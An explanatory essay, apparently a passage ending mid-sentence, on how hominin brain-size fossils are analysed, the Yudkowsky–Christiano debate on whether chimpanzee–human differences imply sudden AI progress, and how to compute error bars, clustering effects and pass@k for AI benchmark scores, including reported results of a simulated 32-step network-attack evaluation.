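Larger primates tend to have larger brains, and hominins became larger over time. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) uses the relation between brain and body size in other primates to predict each hominin's endocranial volume (ECV) from its body mass and place in the family tree. The data behind the predictions exclude all hominins, because including an extreme species would shift the expected value towards it. The predicted ECV for a primate with the body mass of *H. sapiens* is 438 ml.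 The average for the 66 *H. sapiens* fossils in the paper's data is 1,478 ml, which is 238% more.

Other hominins also had brains well above the volume expected for their body mass. The excess is lowest in the heavy-jawed *Paranthropus boisei*, at 51%, followed by 57% for *A. africanus*, 98% for *H. habilis*, 121% for *H. erectus* and 201% for Neanderthals. *H. sapiens* has 3.4 times the expected volume, compared with 3.0 times for Neanderthals. When Miller and colleagues ignored body mass, humans were not an outlier, because primate brain volumes already range upwards from under 2 ml in mouse lemurs.

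They also asked whether the relation between brain and body had shifted at particular points in the tree. On one version of the hominin family tree, the best model had a series of shifts towards larger brains along the human line. On another, the best model had no shifts, although the rejected models included much the same ones. In a further test, the best model was accelerating growth with a consistent direction, but it was only slightly better than acceleration without one. All of these results are based on one average per species for nine hominins. The method can't show whether brains grew while a species lasted or only when a new one appeared.

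### How the width of a time bin changes the answer

Gingerich merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens from 98 dates, covering 3.2 million years, without dividing them by species. Where the studies disagreed about a skull's volume or age, he took the median. A straight line fitted to the logged volumes shows growth of about 52% per million years. Assuming 25 years per generation, that is about 0.0001 SD per generation, which adds up to 13 SDs over the 3.2 million years.

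Nobody can measure how much brain volume changed from one generation of *H. erectus* to the next, so Gingerich inferred it. He compared volumes at 4,747 pairs of dates and plotted the difference in volume against the number of generations in between, both on log scales. With steady growth, twice the interval gives twice the difference, and the plot has a slope of 1. A random walk, in which each change is as likely to be down as up, has a slope of 0.5. Stasis, in which volumes fluctuate around a fixed level, has a slope of 0. The slope for the skulls was 0.29, between stasis and a random walk. Extending the line back to an interval of one generation gave a typical change of 0.15 SD, which is also the median of 814 rates that biologists have measured in living populations.

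If every step were 0.15 SD upwards, brain volume would cover the whole 13 SDs in fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. Even a random walk with steps of that size would typically end about 54 SDs from its starting point after 3.2 million years. On this estimate, almost all the changes cancelled out.

The estimate is probably too high, though. The series has fewer than three skulls per date, and two adults from one unchanging population differ by about 1.1 SDs on average. Brain volumes at nearby dates can therefore differ widely without any evolution, which raises the line at short time intervals.

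To reduce the noise, Gingerich sorted the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the error of a typical date, and worked with the average of each bin. The inferred step fell from 0.15 SD to 0.009, and to 0.003 when he also smoothed each bin with its neighbours. He then tested whether each run of at least five bins differed from a random walk. He found four phases: stasis from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, stasis until 0.7 million, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries are approximate, since some runs that begin 2.3 million years ago count as growth and some that end 1.7 million years ago count as stasis.

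Other bin widths give other answers from the same skulls:

| Grouping of the fossils | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Every date separate | mostly stasis |
| 50,000-year bins | stasis, random, stasis, random |
| 100,000-year bins | stasis, growth, stasis, growth |
| 200,000-year bins | random, growth, random, growth |
| One line through everything | growth throughout |

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) point out in *Through Time and Across Traits* that a slow trend under a lot of noise behaves this way. If the 233 skulls were spread evenly over the period, a 50,000-year bin would hold three or four of them. The standard error of the difference between neighbouring bins would be about 0.75 SD, while the long-term trend adds only 0.2 SD from one bin to the next. With 200,000-year bins, the trend adds 0.8 SD and the standard error falls to 0.4 SD. So "stasis" at the finest scale is weak evidence that brains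 had stopped growing. The turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago are better supported, because they show up at most bin widths.

Weber's analysis supports the earliest of them. He fitted a line with two bends to his 193 fossils, and the bends fell at about 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. He chose two bends because he could see two in the plot. He also worked in millilitres, a scale on which even growth at a constant percentage rate curves upwards. Weber calls such changes quantum leaps, but he acknowledges that to an archaeologist 40,000 years from now, the past century of small advances in genetics and computing would look like one sudden leap.

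### Static species or growing ones

Even a smooth rise in average brain volume across hominins doesn't show that brains grew within any one species. Under *punctuated equilibrium*, a theory by the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, a species changes quickly when it splits off from its parent and then stays much the same until it dies out. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, Gould and Eldredge held that nobody had detected gradual change within any hominin species. They attributed the rise to species with larger brains lasting or multiplying while species with smaller ones disappeared.

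Tattersall reads the fossils similarly, arguing that most if not all increases came with new species. The East African skulls that palaeontologists often assign to *H. ergaster* show no consistent increase in brain volume over some 800,000 years. *H. heidelbergensis* then appears around 600,000 years ago with a mean brain volume of 1,227 ml. The 448,000-year-old hominins of the Sima de los Huesos in Spain have almost the same mean, and the Neanderthals, their presumed descendants, have brains about 15% larger. Stone tools had no visible effect on the brain size of the australopiths who first made them, though they might have been expected to favour bigger brains. If species were this static, competition within a species would be a poor explanation for the increases, and Tattersall looks instead to competition between species.

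Gradualists reply that one can measure how much of the rise comes from each source. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* by splitting the change in the overall average into growth within lineages (lines of ancestors and descendants), the appearance of new lineages and the disappearance of old ones. For example, two lineages with brain volumes of 500 and 700 ml have an average of 600 ml. If the smaller-brained lineage dies out, the other grows to 720 ml and a new one appears at 800 ml, the average rises to 760 ml. The disappearance accounts for 100 ml of that 160 ml increase, the new lineage for 40 ml and growth within the surviving lineage for 20 ml, although growth alone could have produced the same increase.

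For the real fossils, growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase in average brain volume when Du and colleagues sorted them into few lineages, and 64% when they sorted them into many. The appearance and disappearance of lineages contributed less under both classifications, but it mattered at particular times. The average rose around 2 million years ago as larger-brained *Homo* appeared and southern African australopiths disappeared, and again after 1.4 million years ago with the loss of the East African *Paranthropus*. In a separate comparison of six models, a gradual trend fit the hominins as a whole far better than a random walk or a switch between two static levels.

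Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar result by a different method. They split the date of each of 285 skulls into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. After accounting for body mass and evolutionary relationships, they found that later members of a species had larger brains, but later species did not. If brains grew only when new species appeared, the opposite would be true. Growth was slow in *A. africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals. The number of splits in a species' ancestry did not predict its brain size, which counts against the idea that splitting itself drives the change.

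Species still differed in brain volume, but in the model those differences go with differences in body mass. Body mass changed a lot. Miller and colleagues put the average female at 30 kg in *A. africanus* and 57 kg in *H. erectus*. Tattersall doesn't correct brain volumes for body size, so some of the steps he sees may be steps in body size. The correction has a weakness too, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass value of their own, and Püschel and colleagues gave them values drawn at random from the range for their species. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 such datasets and 1,000 family trees, and estimating the missing masses in another way made no material difference.

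Gradual and punctuated accounts of brain growth are closer at fine time scales than they appear. Du and colleagues calculated that steady selection of ordinary strength would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. Brains within lineages grew more slowly than that in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. The researchers concluded that short episodes of selection probably alternated with stasis or random drift, too quickly to show in the fossil record. A defender of punctuated equilibrium could accept these bursts, but the within-lineage results are evidence against the view that they happened mainly when species split.

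### What species labels do to the data

Averaging by species makes gradual growth look like a series of jumps. If brain volume in a single lineage grew continuously at Gingerich's long-term rate, and the lineage were divided into species lasting 500,000 years each, each species' mean would be 23% higher than the previous one's, a d of about 2, even though no generation differed noticeably from its parents. The steps in the table of fossil species average a d of 1.9, so the table can't show whether growth was stepped or smooth.

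Species that lasted longer also have inflated SDs. If a species lasted a million years and its brain volume grew at the same rate throughout, its first members would have brains a third smaller than its last, and the SD of all its skulls together would be about 16% instead of 10%. The d between it and its successor would fall from 4.2 to 2.7. A 100,000-year bin avoids most of this, because the trend adds only 4% in that time. But such a bin still pools 4,000 generations, and any rise and fall in brain volume among them adds to the SD and looks like ordinary variation between individuals.

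A more awkward problem is that palaeontologists draw the boundaries between species and genera partly by brain size. The anatomist Arthur Keith proposed a "cerebral Rubicon" of 750 ml for humanity, and *H. habilis* had trouble gaining acceptance as *Homo* partly because its braincases were well below that. Tattersall cites the two large skulls of *Kenyanthropus rudolfensis*, at 752 and 825 ml, as support for separating them from *H. habilis*, whose largest braincase is 687 ml. If they are separated, the difference counts as a step between species, but within a single species it would be variation, or growth over time if the larger skulls were later.

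On Java, the evidence for an increase in brain volume within a single species depends on how the skulls are classified. Skulls usually classed as *H. erectus* average 917 ml at Sangiran (the oldest of three sites), 986 ml at Sambungmacan and 1,148 ml at Ngandong (the youngest). Tattersall accepts this as a striking trend and perhaps the one clear exception to stasis within species. He adds that it fades if the Ngandong skulls are a separate species, which he thinks is possible.

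Both sides can exploit the choice of how to group fossils. Someone who divides them into many species will find little growth within each, while someone who links species into long lineages will count the steps between them as growth. This choice accounts for the entire difference between Du and colleagues' 88% and 64%. Püschel and colleagues tested its effect most thoroughly. They assigned disputed skulls at random to the species that experts had proposed for them, and in other runs merged *H. habilis* with *H. rudolfensis* or combined the various forms of *H. erectus*. They found growth within species in every variant. The within-species reading is therefore better supported at present, though some accepted species may still contain several unrecognised ones, as Tattersall suspects.

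More skulls would help more than better statistics. *Australopithecus anamensis*, *A. garhi* and *A. sediba* have one measurable braincase each, so the mean for each species is a single individual's value. Measurements of the same skull can also differ. Water displacement gave 870 ml for a Javan skull from Ngawi, while a digital scan gave 959 ml, a difference of about one SD. Gingerich's 233 specimens average one per 550 generations. At that rate, a burst of growth that lasted 10,000 years would have about an even chance of leaving no skull. If it left one or two, nobody could recognise the burst from them, because dating errors are around 100,000 years.

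## Chimpanzee and human abilities in the argument about sudden AI progress

Human brains have about three times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in what the two species have achieved is far larger. Humans have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes this as evidence that AI could make a similar leap.

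### The argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky puts the argument most directly in a published exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes, so chimpanzees must already have most of what makes a human brain work. Yet humans can master fields that none of their ancestors encountered, such as metallurgy and nuclear physics, so selection can't have prepared them for each field separately. Brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for all of them. Yudkowsky concludes that some small improvements bring competence in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one. A system with 95% of its successor's technology might then have much less than 10% of the successor's effect on the world.

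*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that humans and chimpanzees differ mainly in how their brains process information, with brain size playing a minor part. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Yudkowsky also argues that because the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, it would have shrunk if better processing had only allowed the same thinking with less tissue. Brains grew, so some of the improvements must have made extra tissue more worthwhile. This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but Yudkowsky admits that it reveals very little about how large the returns were.

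According to the argument, a small change to the brain causes an abrupt, large change in ability. Comparing chimpanzees with humans can't establish this, because two data points are equally compatible with a steady climb and a sudden step. The two species' common ancestor lived about six million years ago, and the species that could settle the question, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Some of their braincases survive, but researchers can't test their reasoning.

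### Selection pressures and culture

Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection had not been favouring the ability to do science, invent technology or accumulate culture in chimpanzees. They survive and reproduce without doing these things, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at them. Traits that selection favours change gradually, but others can change very quickly as side effects. AI developers deliberately make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily. If he is right, jumps should be rarer on measures that developers work to improve than on others.

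He adds that the probability of this explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose changing selection pressures had a 50% chance of producing an apparent leap like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap would then be at most twice as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy (100% against 50%), so observing it can at most double the odds of jumpiness. If the chance were only 10%, the odds could rise as much as tenfold.

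Yudkowsky grants that the path to general intelligence should look somewhat different when developers aim for it, but he calls the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano points out that AI might develop differently from hominins and then assumes, without deriving it from anything, that AI will develop smoothly. Human evolution shows that natural selection could produce wide generality, but not that developers will reach it without first building weaker systems that are already very useful. The two men disagree about whether developers will build such systems first.

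Another reply attributes much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to accumulated knowledge. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, call their version the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that young children have special skills for learning from other people and use those skills to acquire most of their other distinctive abilities, so a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of those abilities.

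Some historical evidence supports this reply. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, dates the great accelerations in human growth to the arrival of farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Human brains did not become correspondingly larger at these times. People with brains at least as large as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal tools.

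In 2013, Yudkowsky considered how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from individual brains. Humans are also far more numerous and communicate much better, and crediting more of the Moon landing to numbers or writing leaves less to credit to individual brains. He also noted that these causes depend on each other. For example, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

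If accumulating knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, further improvements in communication may bring much smaller gains than crossing it did. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. For AI, the threshold view suggests that the human leap won't recur in the same form, because language models learn from a vast body of human text from the start. Someone who expects a jump can reply that models' ability to use that text could still improve suddenly.

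### Ngo's assessment

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their systems. If the reply depends on both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of being correct. Yet Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect very fast progress, because he considered the arguments speculative and knew they covered only a few of the relevant factors.

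He considered three possible explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to the most likely one, that culture would have benefited them but was hard for natural selection to favour. For example, an animal born with a slight talent for language gains little from it if no other animal can understand it.

Ngo gave 40% to the idea that culture isn't very useful until a species has other skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copies lasts about ten links on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. A modest gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long knowledge survives, regardless of what selection had been favouring. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

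Ngo pointed out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If more computing power multiplies the value of an insight, a late discovery will also cause a bigger jump than an early one. These worries are reasonable, but Ngo's 30% threshold may be too high. Developers can miss many simple improvements and still differ from natural selection in the way that matters to Christiano, because they keep choosing systems for their usefulness.

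### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested the cultural hypothesis by giving the same 16 tasks to apes and to children too young for school. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach food. The social tasks concerned learning by watching, communicating, and following another's gaze or intentions. Each ape and child did all the tasks, which took three to five hours in total.

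| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Age | 2.5 years | 3–21 years | 3–10 years |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Differences between species accounted for 14% of the variation in physical scores and 72% of the variation in social scores. If all groups had the same SD, the social share implies a d of about 3.2 between children and apes, or an overlap of roughly 11%. This d exceeds the taxonomists' cut-off of 2.56, though even at that distance many individuals fall between the two groups. On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees overlapped almost completely. The chimpanzees differed more from the orangutans than from the children, with a d of about 1.2 and an overlap of 55%.

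The children and chimpanzees had equal averages on the physical tasks, but each group did better on some of them. The children were better at tracking a reward after an invisible displacement and at three of the four tasks on causes. The chimpanzees were better at following rewards that changed places, combining quantities and using the stick. The children did better on five of the six social tasks.

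The children's age explains part of this pattern. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The physical overlap is therefore weak evidence about people in general. The same children's large lead on the social tasks is more informative, because a general advantage in intelligence should have put them ahead on both kinds of task. Wobber and colleagues (2014) note that humans and other apes are much more alike in abilities that emerge in the first months of life than in later ones, so older children would presumably have outperformed chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

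The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to read the gaze and gestures of another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The battery has a more basic limitation. The researchers took most of its items from earlier primate studies and tried out the new ones on apes, so it contains nothing that only an educated adult could do. Researchers have since given it to many other species, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, with far smaller brains, performed much like the apes. The battery therefore can't be measuring much of what it takes to build a power station.

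### The best chimpanzee against untrained humans

In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, had beaten people at a memory task. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He was correct about 79% of the time. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that none of the nine humans who tried the task came close.

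Ayumu's first place is weak evidence of a difference between the species. Cook (2010) points out that he was the only one of six chimpanzees to reach this level. If chimpanzees and humans were equally good at the task, the best of six chimpanzees would beat a randomly chosen person six times out of seven, since each of the seven would be equally likely to come first. The best of all 15 participants would be a chimpanzee 40% of the time. The size of Ayumu's lead is better evidence, but only if the two groups were equally prepared.

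The chimpanzees had practised an easier version of the task, in which the numerals stayed visible until the first touch. They did about 200 trials a day, five or six days a week, or roughly 50,000 a year. The humans had almost no practice. When Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task, both matched Ayumu's accuracy.

Two trained people are enough to refute the claim that humans can't do what Ayumu did, but far too few to estimate how well people in general would do after training. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees that were right 80% of the time with eight numerals, a harder task than the one on which the trained humans matched Ayumu. A proper comparison would train random samples of both species equally and report every individual's score.

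Even then, the scores wouldn't measure memory alone. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, accuracy fell as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible, so some of the errors came from difficulty putting the numbers in order.

### From individuals to societies

Two groups of individuals can overlap on every task while the societies they form don't overlap at all. One reason is that large projects need many things to go right. A group that gets each step of a 50-step project right 99% of the time completes the project in 61% of its attempts, while a group that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in only 0.5%. Yudkowsky's power station is such a project because it requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy together.

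Averaging has a similar effect. Two populations with a d of 0.2 overlap by 92%. But the SD of averages of 10,000 individuals is only a hundredth of the SD of individuals, so the averages of two such groups, one from each population, differ by 20 of these smaller SDs. Results that depend on the combined work of thousands of people can therefore show no overlap between groups, even though the individuals are hard to tell apart. Societies can also copy the best solution any member has found, and with language they can keep it after that member dies.

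The verdict on humans and chimpanzees therefore depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks (children aged 2.5) | almost complete overlap |
| Reaching food with a stick (the same children) | chimpanzees ahead |
| Social tasks (the same children) | about 11% overlap |
| Five briefly shown numerals | two trained humans level with the best chimpanzee |
| Population today | far more humans |
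| Nuclear power and space flight | humans only |

The last two results also depend on the date. Humans would have scored zero on space flight for nearly all of their history, with much the same brains. Yudkowsky accepts that later progress needed no new brain design, and he takes this as further evidence of how general the existing design was. But the Moon landing therefore can't show when the decisive change happened, or how much of it happened inside the brain. His argument goes from technology to cognition and from cognition to impact, and a jump in impact could come from either step.

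Forecasters should therefore choose the outcome that matches their question. Human space flight is weak evidence about whether the next AI system will score far above the current one. If the concern is a sudden shift in power, overlapping test scores shouldn't be very reassuring, because small differences between individuals can add up to very large ones between groups.

### How wide is the human range?

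A familiar picture, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, places a village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees far below both. If it is accurate, AI could go from the bottom of the human range to the top almost before anyone noticed.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, criticises one argument for this view, that the steps between human brains must be small because all human brains are nearly identical in design. She compares people to a yard of rocket cars that share a design but have very different top speeds. Fixing a car that is slow because of a broken fuel tank may take only an afternoon. Designing the first car that moves at all is much harder, and the broken car gives no reason to think that whoever manages it will soon have a rocket car.

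Harmful mutations may be the human equivalent of the broken tank. New ones keep arising as selection removes old ones, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. We could then infer very little from the human range about how long AI developers will take to cross it. Grace doesn't claim to know how much of the variation comes from mutations, only that they could plausibly account for a lot of it.

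In a reply to a reader, she suggests comparing species instead. If a trait is useless below some threshold, species should have either almost none of it or a lot, as with flight. Animals seem to her to be spread along a spectrum of intelligence, which counts against such a threshold, though she says she may be wrong.

How wide the human range is also depends on the units. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of a thousand on many physical and mental measures and found that the best typically did two or three times as well as the worst. Scientific output varies far more. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was well over twice as scientifically productive as an average person of his time, though his brain was apparently not twice as large. In chess, strong players beat beginners almost every time, and computers took about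 thirty years to cross the human range, from beating amateurs in the 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997.

Measuring in human SDs doesn't remove the problem, because an SD describes how much people differ from one another and doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability. The 839 ml difference between the average human and chimpanzee brain is about 7 human SDs but roughly 21 chimpanzee SDs. If people became more alike, chimpanzees would be more human SDs away even if neither species' average changed.

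The difficulty is clearer with IQ tests, which rank people against each other and set the SD at 15 points, so a score of 130 is better than about 98% of people's scores. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in eight billion is more than 6.3 SDs above the mean. A claim that an AI system is 10 human SDs above the average person therefore extends the curve beyond the range where there are people to compare the system with.

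The scale may not measure the same thing in both species. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* analysed correlations between test results in 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds. Both species had a similar factor for spatial ability, but the remaining results formed one factor in the chimpanzees and two in the children. Combining all the results into a single score and dividing by the human SD hides that difference.

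Claims about the tails can also make two species sound closer than they are. The reader to whom Grace replied guessed that one chimpanzee in 10,000 might do as well on an abstract pattern test as a person with an IQ of 70. Such a chimpanzee would be 3.7 SDs above the chimpanzee mean, and the person is 2 SDs below the human mean. If the guess were right and both species had the same SD, their means would be 5.7 SDs apart and the distributions would overlap by about 0.4%.

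## The spread behind a benchmark score

A model that scores 70% on a benchmark might have scored 67% or 73% with other items of the same kind, or on another attempt at the same items. Researchers can estimate both effects from the results and report them as a standard error (SE). The score also depends on the harness (the software around the model during the test) and the rule for scoring its answers. The tester chooses both, so error bars don't cover them, and changing either can move a score as much as switching to a new model.

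### The standard error of a score

The SE of a mean is the SD divided by the square root of the number of cases, and the SD across items marked right or wrong is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the score. If the n items are independent draws from a large pool of possible questions, the SE of the score is therefore

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

At a score of 50%, the SE is 11 points on 20 items, 5 points on 100, 2.2 on 500 and 0.7 on 5,000.

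Suppose an older model scores 70% and a newer one scores 74%, each on 500 items. Their SEs are 2.05 and 1.96 points. If the two results are independent, the squared SEs add, so the SE of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.96²) = 2.84 points. The 4-point lead is only 1.4 times that SE, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time.

The two results are not independent, though, if both models answered the same 500 items. Some items are hard for almost every model, so a set with many of them lowers both scores and leaves the difference much the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends a paired comparison, which works with the difference between the two models on each item. If the items' marks have a correlation of r between the models, then

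SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With r = 0.7, the SE is 1.56 points, so the same lead is now about 2.6 SE. A lead that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. To show why, the next table sorts the 500 items by which model got them right.

| | Unrelated marks (r = 0) | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 259 | 329 |
| Only the newer model right | 111 | 41 |
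| Only the older model right | 91 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 109 |

The newer model leads by 20 items in both columns. Only the items on which the models disagree contribute to that lead, and its standard error is slightly less than the square root of the number of disagreements. The standard error is about 14 items with 202 disagreements (split 111 to 91) and about 8 items with 62 (split 41 to 21), so the lead is harder to attribute to chance when there are only 62 disagreements.

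Readers can't calculate r, the correlation between the two models' item scores, from two published averages. At r = 0.5, the lead would be 2.0 SE, about the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a reader who sees only "70%" and "74%" can't tell whether the newer model is reliably better. A developer can resolve this by publishing the item results, which it already has. Pairing doesn't change the standardised difference across items, which is still about 0.09.

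### Luck in single attempts

The standard error formula combines variation from the choice of test items with variation from chance in each attempt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* separates the two in an example where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the items, from 0 to 100%. With one attempt per item, a third of the variance comes from differences between items and two thirds from chance in the attempts.

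Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. If the model answers each item twice and the tester averages the marks, the total variance falls by a third. Four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On 500 items, the SE falls from 2.2 points with one attempt to 1.6 with four, but getting it below 1.3 requires more items.

Some testers instead lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. This makes repeated scores agree more closely but may not make them more informative. At a temperature of zero in the same example, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. Attempts no longer vary, but the variance between items triples, and the SE is back at 2.2 points. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, so the paper advises against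 it unless the tester is interested in the model at that temperature.

### Related items

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. A clustered SE accounts for this by including the correlations within each group. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* applied it to results from Anthropic's models on the reading test DROP, the SE rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same SE. On MGSM, which contains 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the SE nearly doubled.

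Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school maths problem from a template. A small language model attempted the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the results:

| Problems in the set | SD of the score | How often a standard 95% interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|
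| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The interval stayed about equally wide throughout because its formula doesn't account for templates. If two models were each tested on a different set of ten templates, a 10-point difference between them would be unremarkable, although it would count as fairly strong evidence under the usual calculation.

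A textbook formula predicts that the SE grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) when a test has m items per group, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between items in a group. In GSM-Symbolic ρ was 0.74, so ten variants per template should multiply the SE by 2.8, but the SD grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu explains that the set with 100 templates used a large part of a limited pool, which made its scores unusually stable.

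Groups matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the SD of a typical system's score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks give about as precise a score as 26 drawn at random.

### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 SE either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many benchmarks for advanced models are too small for this approximation. In their simulated tests of models with known true accuracy, 95% intervals based on 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals made by resampling the results (the bootstrap)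 were no better.

The problem is more obvious at the extremes. If a model gets all 20 items right, s(1 − s) is zero, and so is the SE. The interval then has no width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. Both give roughly 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

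They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of items, so the dispute with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is mostly about how many items it needs. At 100 items, the error from the approximation is small compared with the error from ignoring that some items are related. But the simple formula is least accurate when a model has just moved off zero, or nearly reached 100%, on a handful of long tasks, and claims of a jump often involve such cases.

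Clustered standard errors are also unreliable for a small benchmark, because a few groups give little information about how much groups differ. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Taking ρ from ten other systems' published results raised coverage to about 95%. This method worked less well for scores based on the best of 16 attempts.

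### Systems with the same average

Two systems can both average 50% and still be very different. Suppose a consistent system always solves half the items and never solves the others, while an erratic system solves every item half the time. On a single attempt at 100 items, both have an expected score of 50% and an SE of 5 points. They separate when the tester repeats the test:

| In four attempts at each item | Consistent system | Erratic system |
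|---|---|---|
| Average share solved per attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Items solved at least once | 50% | 94% |
| Items solved every time | 50% | 6% |

If p is the chance of solving an item in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Benchmark makers call this measure pass@k, so pass@1 is the ordinary average score. The chance of succeeding every time is p^k. For the erratic system, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁴) and a 6% chance of succeeding every time (0.5⁴).

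If the erratic system replaced the consistent one, pass@4 would jump by 44 points, reliability would fall by the same amount and the average would not change. The relevant measure depends on the use. An attacker who can retry a break-in needs only one success, while a company that lets a model pay its invoices needs nearly all of them paid correctly.

Counting a success in any of several attempts can also magnify a modest change. If a model's chance of solving each item rises from 1% to 10%, its average score rises by 9 percentage points, but its pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, rises from 15% to 81%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which count single attempts. But OpenAI's exercises on simulated networks count a success in any of 16 attempts, and an Anthropic benchmark of flawed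 financial contracts uses 8. Benchmarks also differ in whether they credit partial success. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 capabilities that a model gains over a browser engine, whereas ExploitGym gives credit only for running arbitrary code.

### The 32-step network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

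Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter analysis, adds that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt. It also describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as almost exactly tied with Mythos Preview on average steps. The same attempts produce very different scores under different rules:

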